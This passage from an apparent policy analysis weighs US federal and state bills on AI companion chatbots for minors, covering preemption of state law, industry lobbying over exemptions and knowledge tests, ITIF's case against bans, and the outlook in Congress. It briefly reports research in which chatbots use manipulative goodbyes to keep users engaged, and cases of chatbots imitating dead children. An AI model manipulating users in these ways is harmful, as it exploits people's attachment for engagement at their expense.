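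The rival bills expressly address their effect on state law. The Youth AI Privacy Act and the GUARD Act both preserve state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. The KIDS Act overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and lets states give minors greater protection. It also preserves state contract, injury and product liability law, so suits like the Raines' could continue. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the House that the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the Congressional Record.

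These clauses are clearer than having no clause at all, but parties could still dispute which law protects people more. If a state required everyone to upload an identity document before using a companion chatbot, its attorney general would argue that the requirement gives minors stronger protection. A company could reply that it weakens protection for users' privacy, and a court applying the phrase "protective of users" would have to weigh one against the other.

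State laws face a bigger threat from outside these bills. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas of people. The House passed the KIDS Act later that month without such a trade. If Congress did agree to one, the silence of Balint's bill on state laws would not protect them, since a later federal law could displace them whether or not hers had passed.

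### Lobbying over definitions

Much of the state lobbying has been about who counts as a chatbot provider and what providers must know about their users. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a recent Oregon law. The bills closely followed the law's structure but differed in three ways that favoured companies.

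Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which might let Meta or Google avoid the rules for some of their most popular chatbots. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. They narrowed when a company owed minors special care, too. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, and Arizona's applied only to minors who held an account.

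Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google and the bills' sponsors didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. He also defended a narrow knowledge test, saying companies can't verify that someone is a minor without invading privacy.

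This is good evidence that Google tried to shape the bills, but weaker evidence that it wrote them. State legislators often copy each other's bills, so the similar wording in six states could have spread that way. Bagchi's privacy argument is also fair, regardless of what his members stand to gain from it. But it is a much weaker argument for exempting chatbots inside other services, because that exemption has little to do with privacy. A 14-year-old can become as attached to a character on Instagram as to one in a separate app.

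Eichen and Leong list four of the six states (Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska) among those that had passed chatbot laws by June, though legislators may have changed the exemptions before the bills passed. Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee.

The federal KIDS Act has its own exemption, under which a company isn't a chatbot provider merely because its website or app includes a chat function "incidental to the primary purpose" of the service. This sensibly excludes a bank with a help chat on its website. Meta could argue that it also excludes the AI characters on Instagram, because Instagram's primary purpose is sharing pictures. The engagement figures in Meta's own research on those characters would weaken that argument.

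Balint's bill has no exemption for chatbots inside other services and no knowledge test. But it leaves enforcement to a single attorney general, as did the bills the critics disliked most. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff and money to enforce such laws. The Department of Justice could face the same shortage.

### ITIF's case against bans

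ITIF argues that most of these bills repeat the mistakes of social media regulation, namely age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. It prefers transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. It also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce inconsistent rules that are expensive to follow and protect children poorly.

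ITIF's best argument is about documented harms. No experiment links a typing bubble or an avatar to dependence, and the trials of memory found little effect on adults' attachment. Banning those features may well remove something useful without any benefit. But the same standard supports action on other features. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a chatbot's manipulative goodbye makes adults stay longer without enjoying it, and reporters documented chatbots imitating dead children. Congress could ban both without costing companies anything worth protecting.

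Most state bills never become law, so the patchwork of state laws is so far smaller than the number of bills suggests. Eichen and Leong describe the laws that have passed as broadly similar. A company could often comply with several at once by following the strictest, as carmakers have long done with California's emissions standards. That is harder for a start-up than for Google, and it would become harder for every company if one state required them to keep records that another required them to delete. A single federal law would solve this problem, but if it were weak and overrode state laws, it would leave children in California less protected.

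Parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't use them, so the default settings matter a lot, as they do with memory. The CHATBOT Act has protective defaults, which are compatible with ITIF's preference for parental choice as long as parents can change them.

### Where the packages stand

The House and Senate have each advanced their own bills and have not agreed on a common text. On the day the House voted, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the Senate's competing measure as an obstacle. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote: the Youth AI Privacy Act, the CHATBOT Act, a bill to study AI toys, and the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly concerns social media and has 75 cosponsors. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several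 senators had called the House package "toothless".

For chatbots, that description is fair. A company could comply with the House's rules by adding a few notices and a reminder, without changing how its companion talks. But the House bill has already passed one chamber, while the Senate's stricter bills still need either time on the Senate floor, which is scarce in December, or the consent of every senator to pass without a debate. If they passed, the House would have to accept them or negotiate.

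Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members try to attach measures that might not get a vote of their own. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that a mid-November package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill included a measure from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that promoted or facilitated the abuse. The measure does not regulate chatbot features, and there is no sign that negotiators have since added any of the chatbot bills.

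Even if the Senate passed the chatbot bills, they would still need to pass the House. In January the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and by mid-November the House had still not taken it up, Mollenkamp reported. The session ends on 3 January, only weeks away, so the chatbot bills will most likely expire along with Balint's. Their sponsors would then have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority, where Pallone is well placed to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee. He helped negotiate the KIDS Act and has acknowledged that some parents want Congress to go further.
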